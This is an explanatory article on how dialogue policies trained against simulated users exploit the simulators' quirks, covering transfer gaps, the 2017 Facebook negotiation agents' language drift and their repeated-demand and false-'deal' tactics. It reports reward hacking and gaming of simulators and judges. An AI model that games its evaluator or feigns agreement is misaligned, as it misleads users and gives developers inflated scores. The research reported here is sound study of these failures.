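# How dialogue policies exploit the quirks of simulated users

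## Training against simulated users, and what counts as exploiting one

Developers often train a conversational system, called the policy, by having it talk to a program that plays the human, called the user simulator. The policy might be a negotiator, a tutor, a booking service or a general assistant. Every simulator responds differently from real people in some regular ways, called quirks. Simulator exploitation occurs when the policy gains reward through a quirk, so that the gain disappears or reverses once people replace the simulator.

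"Policy" and "reward" are terms from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy tries something, a number called the reward records how well it went, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formulation for dialogue. The state holds the information the policy needs about the conversation so far, the action is the system's next move, and the user is part of the environment, which determines the next state from the current state and action. The learning algorithm therefore works the same way whether the user is a person or a simulator, and its adjustments don't depend on why a move earned its reward.

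### Why developers simulate

A dialogue policy that learns by trial and error needs more trials than real users can easily supply. Kwan and colleagues note that training with real users is expensive and slow, and that a policy that starts out bad discourages people from using it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that simulation is safer, because an undertrained model cannot hurt a simulated user. The difference in scale is large. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, updated their dialogue policy on batches of 8,192 samples, while the study in which Suh and colleagues tested their finished assistants with people had 283 participants.

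Logs of past conversations would be even cheaper, but they contain only people's replies to some other system, while a simulator can reply to whatever the policy says. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error in its first turn. A real student would object or get confused, but the log contains no such reaction because the error never happened there, so the tutor gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

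Robotics researchers faced the same trade-off earlier. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) describe simulated physics as faster, cheaper and safer than real hardware. They also warn that the optimiser will exploit any flaw in the physics that raises the simulated score, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the real robot.

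### One pass through the loop

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained policies to book restaurants. The program first draws a goal at random from a database, such as finding a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of town and booking a table for five at 12:15 on Monday. Only the simulator receives the goal, so the policy has to find it out by talking to the simulator.

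The policy and the simulated user then take turns, up to a limit of ten. At each turn the policy picks one of six moves, such as asking what type of restaurant the user wants or presenting a search result, and a template turns the move into a sentence. The reward at the end of the conversation is +1 if the task succeeded or −1 if it failed, minus 0.1 for each additional turn. The learning algorithm raises the probability of moves that led to high reward and lowers that of the others. Training then moves on to the next goal. After every 1,000 conversations, Shi and colleagues froze the policy and measured its success rate over 100 more.

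Training loops that use language models have the same structure, with larger components. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant for open-ended requests. A language model first summarised what a real user had wanted from a recorded conversation, and that summary became the simulator's goal. The simulator and the assistant then sent each other up to five messages each. Two other language models acted as judges. Each read the whole conversation and the goal and gave a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. Because the judges knew the goal and the assistant did not, they could assess whether the assistant had worked out what the user wanted. Training continued until the average reward on a separate set of conversations levelled off.

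In this second loop, the simulator's parameters stay fixed while the policy learns, so any quirks in the simulator are present in every training conversation.

### What plays the human

The oldest simulators follow hand-written rules. The common design, which Kwan and colleagues call agenda-based, keeps a stack of things the user still wants to say or find out and uses rules to choose the next one. Building one takes expertise and patience because even a restaurant search has many corner cases. The simulator supplies the conversation, and a separate formula like the one above turns the outcome into a reward.

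An imitation model uses data instead of rules. Its developers train it only to predict what people said in recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues built theirs from the user's side of about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. This training doesn't teach the model to grade an assistant, so the score has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the judges. The model can still have a large indirect effect on the score. In a negotiation, for example, the deal closes when the simulated partner agrees, and its terms determine the reward, so a model that agrees too easily makes reward too easy to earn.

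A policy can also train through self-play, conversing with a copy of itself or with another model, which may be fixed or may learn too. When both learn, each adapts to the other and has its own reward, usually based on the outcome of the shared task. Self-play saves developers from writing a simulator, but Shi and colleagues warn that they must also design a reward for the simulated user, and that the two agents may end up exploiting the task together.

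Most recent work prompts a large language model to play the user. The prompt contains a goal, the conversation so far and instructions on how to behave. Suh and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and send a fixed signal when satisfied. The source of the reward varies more here than with any other kind of simulator. In the training environment of *LOGIGEN* (2026), the simulated customer only converses, and the reward depends on whether the agent left a database in the correct final state. The customer still controls what the agent finds out, and its stop signal can end the conversation. At the other extreme, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model both simulates the surroundings and calculates the reward.

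*MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator that combines these kinds, trained first on human conversations and then, by reinforcement learning, to show 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Its developers built it in response to the finding that off-the-shelf language models substantially distort how difficult an interaction is.

### The transfer gap

Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns per conversation with its training simulator, and $J_{\text{human}}(\pi)$ the average it earns with people. The transfer gap is the difference:

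$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{human}}(\pi)$$

Both terms should use the same tasks and the same measure, but often they do not. Shi and colleagues, for instance, compared an automatic success rate with people's answers when asked whether the system had solved their problem, counting "partially" as half. Gaps from such comparisons are approximate.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how large the gap can get, in either direction. For a conversation of $H$ turns,

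$$|J_{\text{human}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn and $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulator's replies at turn $i$ differ from people's, averaged over the conversations that the policy has with people. The factor $H-i$ is there because an unrealistic reply affects everything that comes after it, and early replies have more after them. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn, the sum comes to $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten. Small errors can therefore add up to a large gap in a long conversation. The result is only a ceiling, though, and it does not tell whether the simulator flatters the policy or is too hard on it.

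Optimising a policy against a simulator tends to make its simulated score overstate its real performance. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and an imperfect simulator scores each a little too high or too low. The policy with the best score is probably one that the simulator scored too high. More generally, Muratore and colleagues prove that when policies are optimised on a random sample of simulated conditions, the best simulated score is, on average, at least as high as the best score truly attainable. This holds even when the errors have no bias in either direction. Quirks are worse than random errors in this respect because they recur in every conversation, so training can find them repeatedly.

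By the definition above, any rise in $J_{\text{sim}}$ equals the rise in $J_{\text{human}}$ plus the growth of the transfer gap. The training curve shows only this sum, so a rising curve could mean that the policy has learned a real skill, which raises $J_{\text{human}}$, or that it has learned to use a quirk, which widens only the gap.

Suh and colleagues provide a good illustration, because they trained assistants from the same starting model, with the same judges and the same algorithm, and changed only the simulator. Against a prompted language model, the average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale. Against the imitation model it rose from 60.9 to 82.5. On the training side these look like equal successes. People who compared each assistant with the untrained one on writing tasks preferred the first 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss, and the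 second 58.1% of the time. (These are preferences and not judges' scores, so they do not give a transfer gap in the strict sense.)

A gap between an agent's success rates with simulated users and with people points to exploitation when it grows during training while the rate with people stays flat or falls. The gap alone does not prove exploitation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators, even though the study involved no training against any of them. Most of the simulators were easier customers than the people were.

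A small gap between an agent's performance with strong and weak simulated users isn't always a good sign either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares agents trained with each kind of user. In one setting, the agents trained with weak users lost less performance when tested with a weak user instead of a strong one, but only because they had performed worse with the strong user to begin with.

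### What simulator exploitation is not

Wang and colleagues give a clear hypothetical example of true exploitation. An assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document, and the simulated user accepts it with compliments, where a person would have demanded a revision. Over many conversations, the assistant learns to rely on the compliments. Three other situations can look much like exploitation.

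Sometimes the reward is at fault. A customer-service agent that earns more for shorter conversations may rush callers, which earns the reward with real callers as well as simulated ones. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as obtaining high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation process instead of doing the intended task. Simulator exploitation overlaps with reward hacking, most obviously when the simulator does the evaluating. But if only the reward is at fault, $J_{\text{human}}$ rises with $J_{\text{sim}}$ and no gap opens. Replacing the simulator with real people doesn't fix a faulty reward. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the conversations with real people that the automatic check marked as successes, the people themselves judged 33% to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

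A policy can also fail on unfamiliar input. A booking system may fail when a caller asks if anything else is available because its simulator hardly ever asked. Shi and colleagues traced part of the weakness of some of their policies to this request. Such a failure also produces a positive transfer gap, so the gap alone cannot distinguish it from exploitation. The policy was exploiting a quirk if the reward it earned in simulation depended on answers that few people would give, whereas its skill is real but narrow if people would have answered much as the simulator did. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and one training run can easily produce both. Suh and colleagues attribute their first assistant's failure to a mismatch between simulated and real conversations, and also suggest that it had optimised for a narrow band of behaviour specific to its simulator.

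Finally, some tactics are hard on the other side but still legitimate. A negotiator that opens with a high price and concedes slowly may be unpleasant to deal with, but if it gets equally good deals from people, it has learned to negotiate. Beating a simulator can't show this, because a tactic that wins by pressure looks the same there whether or not people would yield to it. If a tactic works on people but is dishonest, the developers have a serious problem, but it lies in what they chose to reward.

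The documented cases range from negotiating agents in 2017 to tool-using agents in 2026. They differ in what simulated the human, whether that simulator also helped determine the reward, and how a person could be harmed. A deal might fail, or the person might not learn a lesson or might believe a false assurance. Every case raises the questions of where quirks come from and how developers can catch a policy using one, and these differences matter for both.

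## Negotiating agents that drifted away from English

The best-known case of dialogue agents losing their human language comes from a negotiation experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent that could bargain with people in ordinary English. In some runs they let two agents learn from conversations with each other, and the agents began to write text that people found hard to follow. Researchers call this language drift, the loss of human grammar, meaning or usage as agents train for task reward. Newspapers turned the episode into a story about frightened engineers shutting the agents down. Other research groups used the same game to look for ways to prevent the drift.

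### The game and its data

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private point value for each type of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They exchange text messages until one signals that they have a deal, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. Players score the value of the items they receive, but if their entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

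In one game from the study, two players had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The first player valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The second valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. They agreed that the first player would get the book and hat and the second would get the balls, for scores of 10 and 6. Players need to talk to find such a deal because neither can see the other's values.

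Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game with each other. They collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 combinations of items and values. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with an average of 7.6 words per turn. The workers reached agreement 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

The researchers then trained an imitation model, a small recurrent neural network, on these dialogues. Each dialogue provided two training examples, one from each player's side. An example began with six numbers, the count and value of each type of item, and the network learned to predict the conversation word by word. A separate component learned to predict the final split. The model wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it was too willing to compromise, so the researchers next trained it to score points.

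### What happened when both agents learned

An agent in this second stage starts out as a copy of the imitation model. It plays a game, and the algorithm then gives each word that it wrote a reward of

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's score in that game, $\mu$ is a running average of earlier scores, $T$ is the length of the conversation in words and $t$ is the position of the word $x_t$. Lewis and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so later words get more of the credit or blame. A word 20 places before the end gets about 36% as much as the last one. Every word from an above-average game becomes more likely, and every word from a below-average game less likely.

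This formula doesn't depend on whether the words form an English sentence. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, made the same point in an interview reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." The agents wrote English at first only because they had learned to during the imitation stage.

A partner that doesn't learn exerts some pressure towards English, since it was trained only on human messages and is likely to respond sensibly only to messages like them. This pressure weakens when both agents learn. Suppose one agent happens to repeat a word, the other answers with a reasonable offer, and both score above average. The update makes the first agent more likely to repeat the word and the second more likely to answer it in the same way. The rule that conflicting entries score zero rewards the agents for understanding each other, but they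 gain nothing from being intelligible to a person.

Lewis and colleagues report the result in one sentence, explaining that they kept the second model fixed because "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". They don't measure how far the language drifted or how well the drifting agents scored. Lewis later told Snopes that the change appeared after thousands of conversations.

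Adrienne LaFrance published a sample of the agents' dialogue in The Atlantic in June 2017, and the linguist Mark Liberman discussed it in the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. One agent, labelled Bob, writes "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other, Alice, replies "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating the last two words several more times. Ten similar messages follow, with small changes in the number of repetitions. A spokesperson for the laboratory told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal.

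Batra thought that the repetitions could carry meaning, as if someone said "the" five times to ask for five of something. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates "i i can i i i everything else" as three items for the speaker and the rest for the partner. This may be right, but the 2017 paper contains no test of it, such as checking whether the number of repetitions matched the number of items in the deal. Liberman was more sceptical. The transcript reminded him of what Google Translate produces from nonsense, and he saw too little information to tell whether it had anything like the structure of a human language. Text generators also repeat themselves when they malfunction, and twelve messages are too few to tell whether the agents were using a code or had broken down.

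### The two remedies

Lewis and colleagues kept their agents' messages in English by changing the training in two ways. They updated only one agent and kept its partner, the imitation model, fixed. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues, which pulled the agent back towards predicting what people would write.

They checked the result with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain of each next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On human messages from the test set, perplexity was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The second model was trained with both remedies, so its perplexity doesn't measure the drift that occurred when both agents learned.

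The rise is about 7%, and Lewis and colleagues caution that it may reflect different decisions about what to say as well as worse language. Another measure didn't worsen. They had each model rank 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a conversation, and noted the position of the message the person had actually sent. Its average position was 521.8 for the imitation model and 517.6 after reinforcement learning, where lower is more human-like. Few of the people who later bargained with the agents seemed to realise they were talking to machines.

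The remedies kept the language usable, but the policy still exploited its partner's quirks. It learned to repeat a demand until the imitation model accepted it, a tactic that worked less well on people.

### The shutdown that did not happen

Facebook's June 2017 engineering blog post about the work mentioned that two learning agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Alarming headlines followed weeks later, and The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), a correction from 1 August, collects several. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Some reports implied that Facebook had shut the system down out of fear.

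Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team did stop the runs in which the agents drifted, because it wanted agents that could talk to people, and it carried on with the remedies in place. A company spokesperson gave a similar reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, and added that the system was experimental, not production software. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes Batra, who pointed out that research on agents inventing their own languages went back decades.

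The story came up again in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI bots, appeared to ask for private channels. Kahn explains that the language of Facebook's agents changed because training rewarded them for deals, whereas the models behind Moltbook's bots had finished training and learned nothing new from one another. The bots' posts about secret channels therefore more likely imitated human writing, including science fiction and perhaps the 2017 press coverage. Some of the posts may also have come from people promoting their own products.

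### Rewarding moves instead of words

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to prevent drift by using the reward to train an agent's strategy but not its wording. The agent's parser uses hand-written rules to turn each incoming message into a coarse dialogue act, so that "I am willing to pay $15" becomes *propose(price=15)*. A neural network, the manager, chooses the next act from fewer than ten types, based only on the sequence of acts so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person once used for that kind of act in a similar context, and fills in the new price or items. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the agent's sentences still come from human templates even if its strategy becomes strange.

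He and colleagues compared this agent with one that learned to write word by word, on the item-division game and on a new task in which a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from the classified-ads site Craigslist. The training data for the new task came from 6,682 human dialogues. Each agent trained against a fixed partner for 5,000 conversations, with no supervised updates in between. Separate versions were rewarded for the agent's own gain, a fair outcome or a long conversation. Mechanical Turk workers then chatted with the agents, or with each other, and rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

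On the Craigslist task, people gave other people an average rating of 4.3. The word-level agent scored 3.0 after imitation training and 1.7 after training for its own gain, while the act-level agent dropped from 3.3 to 2.8. In the item-division game, the word-level agent fell from 3.8 to 1.7 and the act-level agent from 3.2 to 2.8. The word-level agents mostly repeated a few sentences. On Craigslist, the three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything written by the version trained for its own gain, and 100% for the versions trained for fairness and length. One of these agents repeatedly told a seller that the goods were "in good condition condition".

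These agents' language degenerated even though their partner was fixed and so could not develop a code with them. Drift therefore doesn't require both agents to learn, and repetitive text is weak evidence of a private language. For the item-division game, He and colleagues used Lewis and colleagues' code with the supervised updates switched off, which suggests that those updates had helped considerably to preserve the English. The comparison is loose because nobody rated the 2017 agents on this scale.

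The act-level agent that trained for its own gain used cleaner language but still bargained badly, and learned to name a price and refuse to move. In Craigslist negotiations, it reached a deal with only 22% of people, compared with 31% for its word-level counterpart and 91% for pairs of people. He and colleagues blame the fixed partner used in training, which often accepted after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed. They got better results by dropping the reward and using hand-written rules to set prices, with a small concession at each counteroffer. This version reached a deal with 75% of people and was rated 3.6 for human-likeness. The choice of reward can therefore keep an agent's language intact while its strategy still exploits the simulator's quirks.

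Hand-written acts work only where a short list covers most of what people do. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, had the model learn its own list. An encoder reads the conversation and picks a code, the latent action, and a decoder turns the code into a sentence. In the item-division game, the code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows $20^{10}$ (about ten trillion) combinations. Both parts first learn from human dialogues, and reinforcement learning then adjusts only the encoder. Because the encoder makes one decision per turn instead of one per word, it's easier to work out which decision earned the reward.

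The word-level agent in their comparison used the 2017 recipe, with a fixed partner and one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates. Both agents faced the same simulated partner:

| Agent | Average score | Deals reached | Perplexity on human text | Different responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation only | 3.75 | 59% | 5.23 | 109 |
| Word-level, after reward training | 7.61 | 86% | 8.23 | 5 |
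| Latent actions, imitation only | 2.65 | 41% | 5.35 | 58 |
| Latent actions, after reward training | 7.27 | 87% | 6.14 | 202 |

The word-level agent got the highest score in the table using only five sentences. Zhao and colleagues found that it insisted on the hat and the ball until the simulator yielded. Its perplexity rose by 57%, against 7% in the original study, so the 2017 method doesn't reliably limit drift. The latent-action agent scored almost as well and used more varied language than before, such as asking about preferences and trying different offers. Its 202 responses show that it avoided one crude loophole, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test either agent with people, so we don't know whether its negotiating would transfer.

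They also ran an experiment without a simulated user. The agents wrote the system's side of recorded conversations about topics such as trains and hotels, and an automatic script checked whether they had supplied the requested information. Reward training raised the word-level agent's success rate from 61% to 79%, but its replies became chains of placeholders for train numbers, places and days. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human reply, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. Adding one supervised update per hundred reinforcement updates improved the language but limited the success rate. The latent-action agent also reached 79%, and its BLEU score fell only from 19.1 to 12.8. This is reward hacking rather than simulator exploitation, because the flaw was in the scoring script, but the damage to the language looks much the same.

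### A large language model playing itself

The agents of 2017 to 2019 were small networks that had learned their English from a few thousand dialogues. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, repeated the two-sided experiment with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had read a large part of the internet. They also varied how much the players' interests conflict. If the two players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ points to them, the first player's reward is

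$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is the mirror image. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original game. With $\lambda = 1$ both players want the highest total, and with $\lambda = -1$ one player's gain is the other's loss.

In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores and used the new version in the next round, for up to ten rounds. This method is simpler than the word-by-word reinforcement learning of 2017, but both sides changed together, and the main runs used no human dialogues to keep the language from drifting.

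The model's messages remained intelligible. In the original game, its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In the cooperative game, its average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 against itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The scores with people come from 1,175 dialogues with 60 Mechanical Turk workers, who earned 20 cents per point and so had a reason to play well. The share of messages that misstated values, proposed impossible splits or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6% in the original game.

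Most of the improvement came from learning to finish games. GPT-3.5 at first reached valid agreements with itself in only 6.8% of games, and in the original game this rose to 96.4%, or 76.5% with people. Liao and colleagues then looked only at games of the original type that ended in a deal. In these, the model's scores still tended to rise over the rounds when it played itself (a correlation of 0.34) but not when it played people (−0.04), so whatever it had learned about getting a better deal worked only on its own copy.

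There were other signs of narrowing. In the original game, the dialogues got shorter and the vocabulary shrank over the rounds, though in the cooperative game the dialogues got longer and the vocabulary stayed steady or grew. In the strictly competitive game, the copies got better at agreeing with each other but no better against GPT-4, a stronger model, and in preliminary trials they routinely failed to reach agreements with people. In another run of the original game, which started from a model fine-tuned on dialogues generated by GPT-4, the self-play score barely moved between the second and third rounds, from 5.8 to 5.6, while the score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6. This was a single run, so some of the drop may be noise.

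Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to overfit to each other, or that better language models resist the effect. The method probably also helped, because it trains the model only on whole dialogues the model has already produced, most of them in fluent English. This kind of training can narrow the model's habits more easily than it can create new ones.

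### Drift in newer models

Few studies directly test whether current language models drift when they train together. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review of research on how language models represent and communicate information, cites earlier experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela for the claim that agents that start out with human language can still lose it. Researchers also train language models to negotiate through self-play. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several such methods and notes that one, SPIRAL, includes a step to keep the models' reasoning from collapsing.

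The closest recent evidence concerns the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study training that rewards only a correct final answer. The reasoning has the same position there as the messages in the item-division game, since it affects the reward only through the outcome. They define drift as the expected divergence between what people would write and what the model writes:

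$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of human text and $\pi$ is the model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ gets large when the model gives very low probability to text that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on answers alone does not bound this divergence, while supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. The theorem gives a formal reason for the supervised updates of 2017, though it covers purely supervised training, not a mixture of the two.

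Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift counts every departure from human text, including being right more often than people are, so this result is less serious than it sounds. The theorems also establish only what training permits. In their experiments on school mathematics, they had other models read part of a model's reasoning and guess the answer. For two of three small models, reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. They conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, and not when training brings out what it can already do. If the same holds for conversation, it would help explain why GPT-3.5 did not drift away from English in a game that mostly required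 it to follow the rules.

Language models can also settle on a code without any change to their parameters. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two models from different providers play a game in which one must tell the other, over a restricted channel, which object it has. An optimiser rewrites their prompts based only on whether they succeeded. Successful pairs develop a systematic code that also works for new objects, but anyone can read it because it is written in plain text in the prompts. Without such optimisation, models seem to develop less shorthand than people do. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) finds that human pairs shorten their descriptions as they get used to each other, while pairs of models talk much the same way whether or not they share a history.

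Developers still use both kinds of protection from the early studies. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) builds on He and colleagues' separation by using fixed formulas to set every price and a language model only to put the offers into words. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead trains a single model to do both. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of a fixed partner further. A weaker model with fixed parameters writes randomly chosen parts of the stronger model's solution, so the stronger model succeeds only if the weaker one can continue its reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the stronger model learned to drop jargon and kept its accuracy high.

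## Negotiating agents that repeat a demand until the simulated partner gives in

Lewis and colleagues trained their agents in a way that kept their English readable. The agents still did much better against the simulated partner than against people, largely because they kept repeating their demands.

### Scores with the model and with people

Lewis and colleagues tested the imitation model and the reward-trained agent, each with and without rollouts. An agent using rollouts plans by simulating the rest of the conversation before it speaks. Each agent played new item-division games against the imitation model and against Mechanical Turk workers. The table lists the agent's average score first and its partner's second.

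| Agent | Score with the model | Deals with the model | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The reward-trained agent easily beat the model but lost to people. It scored 1.7 points more than the imitation agent in simulation and 0.4 points less with people, so its transfer gap was 2.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the imitation agent. The agent with both reward training and rollouts had a gap of 3.7 points. It also reached a deal in a larger share of games with the model than any other agent, and in a smaller share with people.

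Lewis and colleagues nevertheless argue that their agents improved, and their results partly support this. Rollouts alone raised the score with people from 4.7 to 5.2, nearly level with the human partners. The combined agent was the only one to outscore the people it played, by 4.6 to 4.2. When it did reach a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, against 6.2 for the imitation agent. In 82.4% of its deals, neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 66.2% for the imitation agent.

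But the combined agent's own average with people was no higher than the imitation agent's. It came out ahead because its partners' average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. Looking only at completed deals also flatters a stubborn agent, because it leaves out everyone who refused to give in. Deals worth 8.0 points in 57.2% of games average about 4.6 points per game, while deals worth 6.2 points in 76.5% of games average about 4.7. The combined agent got better deals and lost the whole benefit through the ones that failed. The instructions told players to get as many points as they could, not to beat their partner, and by that standard only rollouts on their own helped. (Lewis and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.)

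### Repeated demands and false agreement

Lewis and colleagues found that agents that trained or planned to maximize reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The combined agent's conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. This persistence sometimes worked. In the game described earlier that ended 10 to 6, the agent asked for the book and the hat, and the person refused and asked for the book. The agent repeated its demand, and the person settled for the three balls.

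In the same game, agents built by He and colleagues also repeated sentences such as "i need the ball". Training the agents with a reward for their own gain cut the share of games with a person that ended in a deal from 70% to 33% for the word-level agent, and from 67% to 38% for the act-level agent. The agents' scores also fell, from 4.7 to 2.9 and from 5.2 to 3.3. These drops are larger than in the 2017 study, perhaps because He and colleagues trained without supervised updates.

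*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the imitation model tends to agree whatever the terms because most of the human dialogues it learned from end in a deal.

The wording of acceptances adds to this tendency. Lewis and colleagues note that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one. The probability of a counter-offer is therefore spread over many sentences, while the probability of accepting is concentrated in a few, such as "deal". They also generated text with a setting that favours likely words, which probably made acceptance even more common.

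Chawla and colleagues give an example in which a reward-trained agent and an imitation model divide two books, one hat and three balls. To the model, the hat was worth 7 points, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The model offered the balls and one book, the agent still demanded the balls and the hat, and the model answered "deal". The agent scored 8, while the model got only the two books and would have lost nothing by refusing.

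Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and that the simulated partner did not capture this preference well.

The combined agent also tended to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from the human dialogues, where messages that begin this way usually come near the end and rarely lead to more bargaining. A partner model trained on those dialogues may therefore accept whatever offer follows. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

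### How repetition pays

An invented example shows how strongly the simulator can favour repetition. Suppose an agent can demand a deal worth 10 points up to $n$ times. Each time, the partner accepts with probability $y$, leaves with probability $q$, or keeps talking. The agent's expected score is

$$10 \cdot \frac{y}{y+q}\,\bigl(1-(1-y-q)^n\bigr)$$

Suppose an agent makes a demand worth 10 points up to ten times. If the simulated partner accepts each time with probability 0.2 and never leaves, the agent earns $10(1-0.8^{10})$, or about 8.9 points, on average. If a person accepts each time with probability 0.1 and leaves with probability 0.3, the agent earns only about 2.5. Offering a compromise worth 6 points that either partner accepts 80% of the time earns 4.8, which is less than repeating the demand earns in simulation but more than it earns with the person.

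Repeating the demand overtakes compromising at the third attempt with the simulated partner, when it is worth about 4.9 points, but never overtakes it with the person, however often the agent repeats the demand. An algorithm trained only on simulated scores will therefore move away from compromising, even though it works better on people.

Repeating the demand beats the compromise because the simulated partner never leaves. If the partner accepted only as often as the person did but still never left, ten repetitions would earn about 6.5 points, more than the compromise. If it accepted with probability 0.2 but left as often as the person, ten repetitions would earn about 4.0 points, less than the compromise.

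### Training against a partner that does not give in

Chawla and colleagues tested this account by changing the training partner. They first trained a standard agent against the imitation model, much as in 2017. They then froze that agent, which rarely conceded, and trained a new agent against it with the same reward. Both sides scored zero if a conversation reached 20 messages. This limit mattered little with a partner that soon accepted, but an agent facing one that rarely conceded had to make concessions itself or risk scoring zero.

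They also trained a fairer agent whose reward was its own score minus three quarters of the difference between the two scores. A deal that gives this agent 8 points and its partner none is worth 2, while a deal that gives each side 6 is worth 6. They used a frozen copy of this agent as a third kind of training partner.

About 100 people played each finished agent. The table compares the agents that trained only for their own score:

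| Training partner | Agent's score with people | People's score | People who left without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Stubborn agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

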